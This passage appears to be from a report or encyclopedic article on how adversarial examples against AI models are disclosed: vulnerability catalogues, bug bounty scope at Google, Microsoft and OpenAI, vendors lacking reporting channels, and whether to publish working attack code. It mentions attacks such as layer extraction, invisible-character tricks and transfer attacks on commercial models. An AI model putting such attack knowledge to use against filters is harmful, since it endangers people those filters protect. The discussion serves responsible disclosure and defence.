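The catalogue's figures give little indication of how common adversarial examples are. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI to sort about 128,000 entries from 2021 to 2025 and classified about 670 (0.52%) as attacks on AI itself, a category much broader than adversarial examples. *CWE-1039*, an entry in MITRE's related list of weakness types, covers adversarial inputs specifically, but since 2025 its description has also included jailbreaks. MITRE advises careful review before applying it to a real flaw.

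Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, mostly ask what harm a wrong answer causes:

| Company | When an altered input qualifies | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2023 rules | It reliably fools a security control in a way an attacker could exploit | A wrong answer with no convincing route to harm |
| Microsoft | It consistently causes wrong outputs and has a demonstrable security impact | A change to the output alone, which Microsoft treats as a content issue |
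| OpenAI, 2026 safety bounty | Case by case, if it leads directly to user harm and has a definite fix | General bypasses of content rules with no demonstrable safety impact |

Google has since launched a separate AI bounty, so its row in the table (Google, 2023) shows how the company reasoned but may not reflect what it pays for now. Microsoft's test in the table comes from Microsoft (2023). Its separate severity guide reserves the top rating for altered inputs that expose another user's data or act on that user's behalf without any action by the user. Most image attacks in published research only change a description, so they would count as content issues.

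OpenAI asks for "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which are hard to provide for a weakness with no known fix. A researcher who shows that altered pictures fool a model 60% of the time may have found something important but have no discrete step to suggest.

Many companies have no suitable channel for reporting adversarial examples. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the 264 vendors had no disclosure channel. Adversarial examples were in scope in 80% of cases, but that figure can only describe the 48 vendors that addressed AI flaws, so at most about 38 of the 264 clearly accepted reports of adversarial examples.

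### Whether to publish a working method

Supporters of publication say it pushes companies to act, and private reports can fail to do so. According to Piao and colleagues, Boucher and colleagues told several companies that invisible characters could mislead their commercial language systems. The companies gave little response, and most did not fix the problem at the time.

Publishing attacks has had mixed results. Researchers have published attacks on image-labelling services since 2016, and the services remain easy to fool. Publication puts more effective pressure on a company when there is a specific change it can make. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues told the affected providers about their method for extracting a layer of a language model before publishing it in 2024, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block or hinder the attack.

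A stronger argument for publication is that it lets others check results. In 2026, three research groups were able to run M-Attack on GPT-5.4 because its code was public, and they got success rates within about a percentage point of each other. Defenders also need working attacks. CERT/CC advised companies to test their models against known attacks and pointed them to public collections.

Opponents reply that a software vendor can write a patch in the weeks before publication, but an AI provider may still have no fix for an adversarial example by then. Anyone who downloads the code can then use it for as long as the weakness lasts. The danger may be greatest for victims of intimate-image abuse, because one successful attack is enough to harm them.

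There is little evidence that released code has led to such abuse. Yuan and colleagues found no calculated perturbations in the Chinese advertisements of 2018, although attack code was already public. But the finding offers little reassurance now, because it predates AI agents that can adapt research code to a new target.

Researchers have differed in what they disclose and to whom. Li and colleagues told the companies whose filters they had fooled, while LabSix posted its altered pictures for anyone to try. Wang and colleagues agreed not to name the cars they tested, which protected the manufacturers but left owners unable to tell whether their own car was the vulnerable one. Notifying vendors is harder when a transfer attack fools ten commercial models, because thousands of products may rely on them.

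Publishing success rates and test conditions seems right in almost every case, because customers need them and they give an attacker little help. Ready-to-run code deserves more caution when it targets a filter that protects particular people. Researchers could give it to providers and to other researchers who ask, and release it later if the providers find a defence. Fewer outsiders could then check the work, and withholding the code may protect people less if AI agents can rebuild the attack from the paper's description.
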